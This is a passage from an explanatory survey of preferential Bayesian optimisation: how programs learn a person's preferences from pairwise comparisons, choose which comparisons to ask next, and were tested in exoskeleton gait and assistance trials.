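| 0.5 | preferred it twice | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | has not seen it | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | rejected it | 0.05 |
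| 1.0 | has not seen it | −0.21 |

The program can also predict the outcome of a comparison that includes an unseen photo. The estimated gap between 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.38. If that gap were known exactly, 0.6 would win with probability 0.70. But the estimate has a variance v of about 0.66, so the predicted probability is Φ(0.38 / √(2σ² + v)), or 0.64. Candidates far from anything the owner has judged have more uncertain scores, and acquisition rules use this uncertainty to select what to show next.

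These numbers depend heavily on ℓ. A smaller value would confine the bumps to the photos she has judged, leaving the program with almost no information about brightness 1.0. Chu and Ghahramani choose ℓ and σ to make the observed answers as probable as possible, but two answers are too few to determine them well. With five sliders, there may be five values of ℓ to choose. Early in a search, the scores therefore depend a good deal on the choices of whoever set up the program.

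A Gaussian process does not require the utility to have a particular shape. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of a woman who prefers three different room temperatures, one each for exercise, work and relaxing, and a Gaussian process can represent all three peaks. They also note that the exact posterior is skewed rather than normal, and that programs can sample from it directly instead of using the Laplace approximation. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct candidates, which is not a problem when one person has judged thirty photos.

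### When no score fits

Suppose the owner prefers photo A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of utilities can match this cycle. If she has answered each question once, Bradley–Terry fits her answers best by giving all three photos the same score, and so gives each answer a probability of one half.

Even if she gives the same three answers a hundred times, the best fit is still three equal scores. Equal scores imply that she has no preference and answers at random, although her answers are perfectly predictable. Hamilton and colleagues describe the underlying restriction. Under Bradley–Terry, a cycle is equally likely in either direction, so a judge who always cycles the same way violates the model.

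Bradley's test of fit can detect such a judge by comparing the model's predictions with the observed win rate for each pair, but it needs many repeats. If the owner followed the cycle 75% of the time, a rough calculation suggests that the test would need about ten comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the cycle. That is thirty answers about only three photos, more than most people would give in a whole search. In practice, a program that uses scores will treat a cycle as noise without anyone noticing.

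In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits well. Where it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, which may sway the comparisons it appears in. Pooling judges can cause a different failure by hiding disagreement between them. In a small test he describes, two people compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Diet 1 had a strength of 0.05 for one taster and 0.53 for the other, but in their pooled scores the diets hardly differed.

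### Predicting pairs instead of scores

A model can avoid the problem by learning the probability that x beats y for every pair, without deriving it from two scores. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, which Javier González and colleagues published in 2017, does this by fitting a Gaussian process that takes the pair as input. Without scores, the program needs one of several other definitions of the best candidate.

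A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate with a probability above one half. There may be no such candidate, as in the cycle of three photos. A Copeland winner beats the most other candidates. According to *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), one always exists, but there may be several, as in the cycle, where all three photos tie with one win each. A Borda winner has the highest average probability of winning.

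These definitions can favour different photos. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average is 55%, and B's is 70%. *Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Dueling Bandit* (2020) contains a similar case, in which the option that beats every rival has an average of 0.615, lower than the Borda winner's. An owner who will keep one photo should probably take A, since she prefers it to either alternative and B's high average comes mainly from beating C, which she doesn't want.

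González and colleagues rank candidates by the soft-Copeland score, the average probability of beating a candidate drawn from the whole parameter space. They call the candidate with the highest score the Condorcet winner, although by the definitions above it is the Borda winner. The two are the same if the answers come from a latent utility, as they did in all their experiments, because they simulated the judge with a utility function and a logistic rule. Their model could accommodate cycles, but they didn't test it on any.

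González and colleagues did show the value of sharing information between similar pairs. On one two-dimensional problem, they ran their method for 200 comparisons, while a duelling-bandit algorithm that treated about 900 settings as unrelated needed around 4,000 to nearly converge. Their method also beat an earlier one that fitted a Gaussian process to utilities. This second result is weak evidence for modelling pairs instead, because the two methods chose their questions differently, and González and colleagues partly attribute the older method's worse results to its greedy choices.

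Modelling pairs takes more data. The input has twice as many dimensions, so five sliders become ten, and the 161,051 possible versions of the photo make almost 13 billion pairs. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports that earlier guarantees which did not assume a Condorcet winner grew with the square of the number of options.

*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, from 2022, generalises Chu and Ghahramani's model to preferences that violate transitivity. Such a pair model can still require that swapping the two photos reverses the prediction, without requiring that the prediction come from a difference in scores. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that these models need a lot of data to learn transitivity where it does hold. When the owner says that A beats B and B beats C, a score model predicts that A beats C, whereas a pair model may need the owner to compare A and C as well.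 For a single judge giving twenty or thirty answers, a slightly wrong score model is likely to be more useful than a pair model with too little data to learn from.

### More than one score, and trees

Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a compromise that gives each candidate several latent utilities. The owner marks every photo she would consider, and the model assumes that she rejects a photo only if another on the screen is better on all the utilities. She can therefore mark both a warm, soft version and a cool, crisp one without implying that they are equally good, which is useful if she can't weigh their merits against each other. The model still requires some consistency, because a photo that she accepts from a large set must also be acceptable in any smaller set that includes it. The polite dinner guest, who takes an apple only when there is also an orange, doesn't meet this requirement.

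Other recent work keeps the single score but replaces the Gaussian process. Cercola and colleagues use a neural network and estimate uncertainty only for its last layer, so their method can handle thousands of comparisons. *DT-PBO*, from December 2025, uses a decision tree that a person can read. The tree uses questions such as "is the brightness at least 0.4?" to divide the parameter space into boxes, and every photo in a box gets the same score.

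To choose a question, the program looks for a dividing line that separates winners from losers. Suppose that in six of ten comparisons the winner is on the brighter side and the loser on the darker, in one it is the reverse, and in three both photos are on the same side. The line scores |0.6 − 0.1| = 0.5, and the program picks the line with the highest score. It then divides each side again, using only comparisons in which both photos fall on that side. Finally, it fits the scores of the boxes to the answers with Thurstone's formula and a Laplace approximation.

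The researchers tested the tree against two Gaussian-process methods on eight artificial utility functions with two to six dimensions. The tree did better on three functions, about as well on three and worse on two, and ran 10 to 400 times faster. It did best where the utility had many sharp ups and downs, and worst on smooth functions, which are probably a closer match for brightness and contrast. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the tree and a Gaussian process both predicted 89% of held-out comparisons correctly. But those comparisons came from complete rankings, so they couldn't contain cycles.

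The tree's advantage is that the owner could see, for instance, that the program has inferred she dislikes dark photos, and object if it's wrong. But the tree can't use ties, and it gives every photo in a box the same score, which is a drawback when she is fine-tuning. Because each box has a single score, the tree also has to treat a cycle among boxes as noise, just as a Gaussian process over utilities does.

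## Choosing the next comparison with a statistical model

Once a program has estimated scores for photos the owner hasn't seen, it can use them to choose what to ask her next. Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh used this idea in 2007 to help digital artists adjust how a computer renders materials. They combined Chu and Ghahramani's model of preferences with expected improvement, a rule from ordinary Bayesian optimisation that picks the candidate with the largest expected gain over the best one so far. Ten years later, *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* gave the approach its present name.

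### The algorithm

1. Ask a few starting questions about pairs spread over the parameter space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the answers so far, using Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's formula for the probability of each answer.
3. Find the pair with the highest value under the acquisition rule.
4. Show the judge that pair and record which candidate she prefers.
5. Go back to step 2, unless she is satisfied or has answered as many questions as planned.
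6. Recommend the candidate with the highest estimated utility.

The judge may never have seen the candidate recommended in step 6, so it's sensible to show it to her next to her favourite before she accepts it.

The starting questions can use up much of the user's patience. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) begins with four random questions for each setting being adjusted, and most later tests do something similar. For a photo with five sliders, that is 20 questions, as many rounds as Ou and colleagues allowed for the whole task.

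Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem. If each photo has five settings, the computer has to choose ten numbers for each pair. It can try thousands of pairs without asking anyone, but the judge has to wait while it does. In Astudillo and colleagues' tests, their rule took 7 to 12 seconds per question. They suggest working out the next question for each possible answer while the judge is looking at the current pair.

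### The expected utility of the better photo

In a 2010 system for designing animations, Brochu and colleagues chose the two candidates separately. The first was the one with the highest estimated utility among those already shown, and the second had the largest expected improvement over it. A newer rule, the expected utility of the best option (EUBO), chooses both together. If f is the latent utility, it picks the pair with the highest value of

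EUBO(x₁, x₂) = E[max(f(x₁), f(x₂))].

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the estimated utilities of the two candidates, and s the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. When the model's uncertainty is normally distributed, the formula becomes

EUBO = μ₁ Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/s) + μ₂ Φ((μ₂ − μ₁)/s) + s φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first two terms weight each estimate by the probability that its candidate is the better one. The third term rewards uncertainty, because if the difference could be large in either direction, the better candidate is probably much better than its estimate.

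Suppose the owner's favourite so far, the incumbent, has an estimated utility of 1.0. One rival is a slight variation on it, with an estimate of 0.8 and s = 0.3. The pair scores 1.0 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 1.05. Another rival is unlike anything she has judged, with an estimate of 0.5 and s = 1.5. That pair scores about 1.38, so the program shows her the unfamiliar photo even though its estimate is lower. It has only a 37% chance of being better than the incumbent, but if it is better, the average gain is about 1.0.

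If the judge never makes mistakes, this rule picks the best possible last question before the program makes its recommendation. The program could recommend the winner of whichever pair it asks about, so the question is worth at least that pair's EUBO. It might do better by recommending a third photo if x₁ wins and a fourth if x₂ wins. But asking her to compare the third and fourth photos directly, and recommending the better one, would be at least as good, so no question can be worth more than the highest EUBO. Astudillo and colleagues prove this for questions with any number of options. The result covers only the last question, so the rule isn't necessarily the best way to plan a series of twenty.

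If the judge makes mistakes, the rule is only approximately optimal. Suppose she chooses x₁ over x₂ with a probability that is a logistic function of (f(x₁) − f(x₂))/λ, where λ measures the noise. Then the question EUBO selects is worth at most about 0.28λ less than the best question would be with an error-free judge. When λ = 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the possible loss of 0.28 is quite large compared with the apparent gain of 0.38 from the unfamiliar photo.

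Expected improvement can fail if a program uses it to choose both candidates at once, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Once the program has a good estimate of the incumbent's utility, showing it again can't produce an improvement, so the program selects other candidates. That makes sense when each test returns a score, but with comparisons, showing the incumbent again is the main way to find out whether a new candidate is better. Without it, the judge compares new candidates with one another, and the program doesn't learn whether any of them beats the incumbent. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which this search never closes the gap to the best candidate, however many comparisons it uses. Always including the incumbent in the pair avoids the problem, and choosing its rival by expected improvement then gives the same result as EUBO.

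### Drawing a possible taste at random

Thompson sampling chooses which candidates to compare by drawing at random from the fitted model, so it doesn't need a formula for how good a question is. The model assigns a probability to every possible utility function. The program draws one function according to these probabilities and finds the candidate with the highest utility under it, then does the same with a second, independent draw. The judge compares the two candidates. The chance that a draw selects a given candidate equals the model's probability that the candidate is the best, so the search explores widely at first and narrows as answers accumulate.

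Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) use this double draw in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so the program measures each candidate against a fixed reference photo. The paper proves that the choice of reference makes no difference, because every function drawn from the model can be written as f(x) − f(x′). The program can therefore search five settings twice instead of ten settings once. Rules that add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate can pick a different candidate when the reference changes.

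González and colleagues used an earlier form of duelling Thompson sampling with their soft-Copeland score, which is a candidate's average probability of beating another chosen at random. Calculating this average requires integrating over the whole parameter space, which Astudillo and colleagues consider intractable even with a moderate number of settings.

The weakness of Thompson sampling is that it ignores how informative the answer will be. If the incumbent and the unfamiliar photo were the only two candidates, each draw would pick the unfamiliar one 37% of the time, so both draws would pick the same photo in 53% of rounds, leaving nothing to compare. With sliders, the two draws will rarely match exactly, but they will often be nearly identical once the search has closed in on a good photo.

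### Looking one answer ahead

The knowledge gradient is a rule that measures how much an answer would improve the program's recommendation. For each pair, the program imagines that x₁ wins, updates all its estimates and notes the highest one. It does the same for a win by x₂, then averages the two results by the probability of each answer:

KG(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁ wins) × maxₓ E[f(x) | x₁ wins] + P(x₂ wins) × maxₓ E[f(x) | x₂ wins].

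The value of a question is the expected highest estimate after the judge answers, minus the current highest estimate. Choosing the question with the greatest value gives the same result as EUBO if the judge never makes errors. Researchers had long thought the updated estimates were too hard to calculate exactly when the judge can make errors, so they used EUBO as an approximation.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the updated estimates. Under Thurstone's model, saying that x₁ won is the same as saying that f(x₁) − f(x₂) plus a normal error is positive, and statisticians already knew the average of one normal variable when another is positive. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for any photo x after a win by x₁ is

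μ(x) + [φ(τ)/Φ(τ)] × Cov(f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / √(s² + 1),

where τ = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(s² + 1). The estimate for x goes up if the model expects x to be good when x₁ is better than x₂. The formula is exact only for the look-ahead, because the Gaussian process it starts from is still an approximation.

The two rules can assign quite different values to the same question. The table uses the earlier example of the owner's incumbent and its two rivals. For simplicity, it assumes that the incumbent's utility is known to be 1.0 and that the program can recommend only the photos in the pair.

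| Rival | Estimated utility | Standard deviation of the difference | EUBO | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight variation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar photo | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.28 |

The first question has no value under the knowledge gradient because, even if the slight variation won, its estimate would rise only to 0.88 and the program would still recommend the incumbent. If the unfamiliar photo won, its estimate would rise to about 1.73, enough to change the recommendation. EUBO gives the first question some value because it ignores the chance that the owner picks the wrong photo.

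### Results from simulated judges

Nearly all the evidence about these rules comes from tests that use formulas in place of human judges. Astudillo and colleagues used six problems with four to seven settings, including a car design and sushi preferences. For one problem, people had made 100 comparisons of computer-animated particles, choosing which looked more like fire. The researchers fitted a model to those answers and used it as the judge, so the preferences were partly realistic but the errors were simulated. Each rule chose 150 questions after the random starting ones. When each question offered two options, EUBO did best on five of the six problems. It needed fewer questions to reach the same quality when the judge picked from four options instead of two, but going from four to six helped less.

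Wu and Gardner tested six functions with two to seven settings, asking 100 questions after the initial ones. They set the noise so that the judge made mistakes on either 10% or 30% of comparisons among the best 1% of candidates. At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient beat EUBO, expected improvement and random questions on five of the six functions, and it stayed ahead on most functions at the higher level. A newer version of expected improvement was also competitive, although it still made no allowance for comparisons. This is consistent with the case in which expected improvement gets stuck, because that happens only when the program has a precise estimate of the incumbent's utility, which may take more questions than a person would answer.

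In a separate case study with an error-free judge, EUBO finished slightly closer to the optimum than the knowledge gradient, with a gap of 0.0182 compared with 0.0191, but the difference is too small to matter. EUBO chose nearly identical pairs close to the estimated peak, while the knowledge gradient chose candidates on either side of it. People often can't tell two nearly identical photos apart, as a formula always can, so the knowledge gradient's questions seem better suited to a human judge. However, the knowledge gradient needs a realistic noise level. In this case it allowed for mistakes that the judge never made, which made it too cautious.

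These tests compare the rules with one another and with random questions, but not with breeding, and no study seems to give both methods the same judges and task. Comparing the methods by number of answers would be unfair, because someone breeding photos may look at 240 candidates but can select several with a few clicks, while 40 comparisons show her at most 80 candidates and require 40 decisions. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of the judge's time and then show her the two final photos without labels.

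### What the proofs assume

Theorists measure a search by its regret, which is the difference in utility between the best candidate and the candidates it shows, added up over all T questions. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per question shrinks towards zero.

In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved the first such bound for comparisons in a continuous parameter space to depend on how complicated the utility function can be. Their program keeps every utility function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then looks for the candidate that could have the largest advantage over the last one shown under any of these functions. The candidate is good if that optimistic estimate is right, and otherwise the answer helps to eliminate the functions that produced it.

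For the smooth kernel used in the brightness example, the bound on total regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. The average loss then shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many questions. Lazzaro and colleagues prove a bound for Thompson sampling that grows as T^(1/2), so halving the average loss takes only four times as many. This rate matches the standard result for Thompson sampling when each test returns a noisy score. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (2024) had already reached the same rate with a different way of choosing pairs.

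Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, tightened the bound further by having the program choose its questions in batches. They conclude that a search needs no more comparisons than scores to find a nearly optimal candidate, but this is true only of the rate, and a practical search may still need many times more comparisons than scores. In Lazzaro and colleagues' experiments, a search that received scores had much lower regret after the same number of questions. Comparisons were better only when they were sufficiently cheaper than scores.

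One reason is that lopsided comparisons contain little information. The proof depends on the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all pairs of candidates, where p is the probability that the better one wins. This value is 4 if every comparison is a coin toss, but about 150 if some candidates differ by five units of utility. The proof has to allow more room for error as this value grows.

Another practical problem is the number of comparisons. Lazzaro and colleagues' most realistic test searched 63 catalysts for the one that produced the most hydrogen, using recorded yields to simulate the answers. It ran for 800 comparisons, although 63 catalysts form only 1,953 pairs.

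These proofs all make similar assumptions. The settings have fixed limits, the utility function is smooth in a precise sense, and the probability of each answer follows a known formula, usually Bradley and Terry's. The most important assumption is that a single utility function applies throughout and never changes. The proofs therefore don't cover drift in the owner's taste, and if it does drift, more questions could narrow the program's uncertainty around a compromise between her old taste and her new one.

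Astudillo and colleagues' guarantee for EUBO holds under different conditions. They prove that the expected loss of the final recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions, but only for a finite set of candidates. In their examples, either any two candidates differ in utility by at least some minimum amount, or the judge is equally likely to pick the better one however close they are. Neither example fits a slider, where neighbouring settings are almost equally good and are the hardest to compare.

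A proof also doesn't show that a program works well in practice. In Xu and colleagues' tests, their method had the best average result on six of seven functions after 30 questions. But *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they tuned it using the hidden function's values, which nobody has when the judge is a person. Even with the same tuning, Xu and colleagues' method did worse than EUBO on three of the four functions that Erarslan and colleagues could test it on. Such rankings depend a good deal on how the researchers set up each method.

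### Searching many settings

Five sliders are manageable, but a design with fifty settings has far more combinations, and each comparison still gives at most one bit of information. One remedy is to ask a question whose answer gives more information.

In 2017, Koyama and three co-authors introduced sequential line search. The program draws a line through the parameter space from the best photo so far to one that the acquisition rule selects, and the judge uses a single slider to choose a point on the line. Suppose the line runs from (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5). At the midpoint, the settings are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.55, 0.45), so moving the slider changes all five at once. The program records that the judge prefers the chosen point to both ends, refits its model and draws a new line. Because the best photo so far is on the line, the judge can always keep it if nothing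 else looks better.

Sequential Gallery (Koyama et al., 2020) extends the idea to a plane. The program displays a grid of photos from the plane, and the judge zooms in on the ones she likes before choosing. In simulations, the search took fewer rounds than the alternatives, and a preliminary study suggested that novices could use it to improve photos.

Choosing a point on a line can count as infinitely many comparisons, as Astudillo and colleagues say of a similar method. In practice, the answer is only as precise as the differences the judge can see, and she has to look at more photos per round. The method also has to produce new candidates almost instantly, which is easy for photos but not for walking patterns that someone has to try out.

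Another remedy is to search only near a candidate that is already good. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) presents three ways to do this. The simplest uses a trust region, a box around the current favourite from which the program takes its new candidates. The box doubles in size after new candidates win several times in a row and halves after several failures. The second method makes one comparison per setting around the current point, estimates which direction is uphill and takes a step that way. The third also estimates how the slope changes, to judge how far to step.

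The researchers tested these methods on functions with up to 96 settings and on controllers for simulated walking robots, one of which had 102 settings. Local search helped most when there were many settings and the utility function had steep peaks. On very smooth functions, searching everywhere was often better, and a local search that began with only two random candidates could get stuck on a poor peak. The trust region was the most robust of the three methods because it starts out wide.

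These searches were far longer than a person would tolerate. The larger robot controller took 1,020 tests, ten per setting, in addition to 510 random tests to find a reasonable starting point. Menn and colleagues used no human judges and acknowledge that real preferences may be inconsistent or depend on context. For a photo with five sliders, there is little reason to confine the search to one area, except perhaps for final adjustments once the owner has a version she likes.

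### Candidates that are costly or hard to tell apart

Most of these methods count only the cost of the judge's answers. That's reasonable for photos, but if each candidate is a batch of food, making two new ones for every question is wasteful. Erarslan and colleagues separate the cost of making a candidate, p, from the cost of a comparison, c. Comparing two new candidates costs 2p + c, comparing one new candidate with the previous one costs p + c, and comparing it with five earlier ones costs p + 5c. If p and c are both 1, a budget of 60 covers 20 comparisons between two new candidates, or 30 between a new candidate and the previous one.

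In simulations of all three approaches using EUBO, comparing two new candidates in each question worked best when candidates took little effort to make, though reusing the previous candidate was only slightly worse. Reusing one worked best when making a candidate took about as much effort as a comparison. When candidates took a great deal of effort to make, it was worth comparing each new one with several earlier ones.

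Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization always compares a new candidate with the one just before it. The judge can also say that she can't tell them apart, and the program learns her just-noticeable difference from these answers. It then picks the candidate whose comparison should reveal the most about the maximum utility. A very close pair will probably produce "no difference", and the outcome of a very unequal pair is easy to predict, so the program favours candidates whose expected difference from the previous one is near her just-noticeable difference.

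The table gives results for the three test functions that the researchers consider most like human tastes. The last three columns show how much less utility the final recommendation had than the best candidate, averaged over 30 runs of 30 rounds each.

| Function | Pairs expected to look the same | EUBO | New method without a threshold | New method with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
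| Six-Hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement came from modelling the threshold, but using it to choose questions also helped. Two simpler acquisition rules that used the threshold only to interpret answers did worse by 0.047 and 0.039 on Branin. EUBO did better than the new method when the judge could distinguish every pair, but worse once she couldn't distinguish about a tenth of them.

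However, the test favoured the new method because the simulated judge followed exactly the model of perception that the method assumes. A real judge's threshold might vary with her attention, or she might say "no difference" when she finds two candidates good in different ways.

Erarslan and colleagues also tried the method with three people operating a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. They adjusted its temperature, water supply and screw speed to get the best texture. Each change took five to ten minutes to affect the product, and judging the result took about as long. Operators had to judge each sample while it was warm, so they could compare it only with the previous one. Each operator completed 30 rounds, the first 15 with settings fixed in advance, and reported no difference two to four times.

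All three operators were satisfied with the final product. They then tried one to four times to improve on it by hand, and preferred none of the results. This is encouraging, but they knew which product the program had recommended, and nobody searched by hand from the start for comparison. At 10 to 20 minutes per round, the search would take five to ten hours, while the usual trial and error can take a full working day. The study therefore shows that people can use the method in a real workplace, but not that it saves time.

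The model also leaves out any effect of the order in which people try the samples. This could be a problem when the new sample is always fresher. If an operator slightly favours warm food, each new sample has an advantage over the last, and the program would treat that advantage as evidence about the machine's settings.

Some candidates fail when tested, as when a drone with badly chosen control settings crashes and someone has to reset the experiment. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) describes a method that lets the user report a crash or mark a result as totally unacceptable. The program then adds artificial comparisons in which that candidate loses to every candidate that worked. After 20 successful trials, a single crash adds 20 such comparisons, which makes the program much less likely to try similar settings. On artificial test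 functions, this reduced crashes by 63%. The method doesn't guarantee safety, because the program can identify a dangerous region only after something has crashed there.

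## Fitting devices and designs to their users

Most tests of preferential search use a formula as the judge, but the food machine's test used its three operators. In other trials, people have chosen their own walking assistance, compared images for a retinal implant, tuned a robot and coloured advertisements. None of these trials had more than 24 participants, but they show how the methods perform with real judges. Wearable devices are harder to compare than photographs because the wearer has to feel each candidate in turn, and her body changes as she gets used to the device.

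### Choosing a way to walk

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that people wear. Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton moves the wearer's legs to restore mobility to people who have trouble walking. Engineers can calculate gaits, or walking patterns, that keep it stable, but they have no formula for which gait a particular person will find comfortable.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019), three able-bodied people searched for their favourite step length. Each tried 20 gaits and compared each with the one before. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps, and the program recorded the requested gait as better than the one they had just tried, although they hadn't felt it yet. Afterwards they walked with the step lengths that the model rated highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them blind. All three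 rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times.

In a second trial, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) adjusted six settings at once, including step length, width and duration (*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*). Six people who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. Then, without announcing the change, the researchers had each person compare the gait that the model rated highest with four random ones. Four people chose it every time, one chose it three times and one chose it only once. Random answers would favour the top-rated gait in at least 20 of the 24 comparisons, as happened here, less than once in a thousand attempts. For the last person, four comparisons are too few to show whether the search had failed or the answers were inconsistent.

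Lighter exoskeletons help people who can already walk by adding torque, or turning force, at a joint. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) adjusted the strength, timing and rise time of hip torque in each direction, six settings in all. Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons among 40 randomly generated torque profiles, then compared their favourite with altered versions of it.

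Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, also adjusted six settings of a hip exoskeleton. Five healthy people who already knew the device made 20 comparisons per search at each of three walking speeds. If someone had no preference, the program counted one vote for each option, which reduced the model's uncertainty without changing the estimated gap between the two options. The final test again began unannounced.

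| Device and settings | People | Questions per search | Final comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atalante, step length | 3 | 20 gaits, each compared with the last | Gaits rated highest, average and lowest | All 3 rankings matched the model |
| Atalante, six gait settings | 6 | 30 gaits, each compared with the last | Random gaits | 20 of 24 choices favoured the result |
| Hip exoskeleton, six torque settings (2025) | 8 | 12 comparisons | Altered versions of the favourite | Mostly favoured the result, but the test failed for 4 people when rise times changed |
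| Hip exoskeleton, six torque settings (2026) | 5 | 20 comparisons | Random profiles | 90.7% of choices favoured the result |

The 90.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a random profile is easy to beat. If a judge ranks all profiles consistently and never makes mistakes, the chance that a profile beats a random one equals the share of profiles it is better than. The best of n random profiles beats n/(n + 1) of the rest on average, so a perfect judge could match this result by trying ten random profiles and keeping the best. Real people do make mistakes, so the optimised profiles were probably better than the figure suggests. Participants also rejected the optimised profiles more often when the random profile was similar, which is when a mistake matters least. Still, a comparison with the best profile someone could find by trying random ones for the same length of time would be more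 convincing.

Ramella and colleagues' altered versions could be a harder test, since they show whether changing the favourite would improve it. But the changes were large. Torque changed by 2 newton-metres out of a range of 3, and timings by 7% of a stride out of a range of 10%. Even so, the test failed for half the participants when the researchers altered rise times. The researchers conclude that people are less sensitive to rise times once the peaks suit them. That may be right, but 12 answers may also have been too few for the program to learn what rise time people wanted.

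Their model had another limitation. It calculated utility as a weighted sum of the six settings,

u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₆f₆,

so a later peak could only be always better or always worse. All eight people ended up with an early peak in the torque that pushes the thigh backwards, on average at 10.9% of the stride when the earliest the program allowed was 10%. Their agreement suggests that people do like early assistance. However, a weighted sum would favour the edge of the range even if someone's real favourite were 13%.

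Liu and colleagues report that the torque curve changed little in the later rounds and interpret this as convergence. The program drew 90% of its candidates from a distribution centred on settings it already rated highly, so the search would tend to narrow even if the judge's answers were inconsistent. As with the headphone curves, convergence of the search is poor evidence of stable preferences.

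Another way to ask each user fewer questions is to start with other people's answers. Liu and colleagues describe an ankle exoskeleton system, published by Lee and colleagues in 2023, that first trained a model on earlier comparisons and then adjusted four settings over about 50 rounds. Ramella and colleagues describe its search as evolutionary. Such a model should help if a new user resembles earlier ones, but people's preferred profiles differ considerably in all these trials, and a model trained on one group may suit another badly.

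### Letting users turn the dials

Asking people to compare settings is useful if they can recognise a good setting more easily than they can find one. Some researchers instead let people adjust the settings themselves. *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022) studied how repeatably people found their preferred settings. Participants walked in ankle exoskeletons and adjusted the size and timing of the peak torque without knowing the values. Exoskeleton Report's *Letting exoskeleton users choose their own settings* (2022) reports 24 participants. A later paper on hip exoskeletons describes these participants as finding their preferred settings reliably by feel alone.

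According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), tuning an exoskeleton to its wearer's preferences was faster than having an expert choose the settings. Experts commonly use height and weight to tune such devices, but these had no effect on what people preferred, so measuring them can't replace asking the wearer.

In that later paper, *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), eleven people who had never walked with an exoskeleton used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton's torque until they found what they wanted. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and the typical person tried about 30 settings, with a range of 16 to 111. One of Liu and colleagues' searches took 20.6 minutes on average, including the final test, but it adjusted six parameters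 instead of four, so the times don't show which method is quicker.

People changed only one timing in 97.5% of their adjustments to the assistance, although the controls let them change several at once. Changing one timing at a time makes it easier to feel what each control does, but people can miss good combinations. For example, a later peak and a later end to the torque might feel better together but worse separately, so someone who tries them one at a time would reject both. Each person also explored only about half the range that the group covered. Schäfer and colleagues suggest giving users more guidance so that they explore more systematically. An optimiser could provide this guidance by occasionally proposing a setting far from those a user has tried, while leaving the user free to make the final adjustments.

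### Remembering one walk during the next

People have to try gaits one after the other and compare them from memory, whereas the owner of a photo can look back and forth between two versions. Tucker and colleagues found that people had trouble remembering more than two gaits at a time, so the team asked them to compare each gait only with the previous one. As with the food machine, reusing the last candidate also saves effort, and in the team's simulations, learning was slowest when candidates were tested in separate pairs.

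Ramella and colleagues kept each walk to 20 seconds, with five seconds between the two, partly so that people wouldn't forget the first before finishing the second. But short walks give the body little time to adjust, and people need a long time to get used to an exoskeleton. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people walked for about 109 minutes over several days before more practice stopped significantly reducing the energy they used. In another study, two half-hour sessions reduced energy use by a further 8.6%.

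Most of these searches therefore finish before a new user has adapted. She may choose gentle assistance because strong assistance feels alarming, then want more of it a week later. This drift differs from growing tired of bright photographs, because the same setting affects a practised body differently. Tucker and colleagues suggest that future programs should allow for changes in preference. In the meantime, it would make sense to train users before the search, or to repeat it after they have worn the device for a few days.

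Adaptation can also bias the comparisons. The user has always had slightly more practice by the time they try the newer gait, so some of their growing comfort will count in its favour. Having the user try an early favourite again near the end would help to reveal this bias.

### Comfort and energy use

People usually measure the success of walking assistance by how much energy it saves the walker. This requires a breathing mask and several minutes per measurement, because the body takes minutes to reach a steady rate of energy use. Liu and colleagues had people walk for five minutes per measurement and used only the last three. The 12 comparisons in Ramella and colleagues' trial took nine minutes of walking, less than two such measurements. Preferences are therefore much quicker to collect, but they don't necessarily lead to the setting that saves the most energy.

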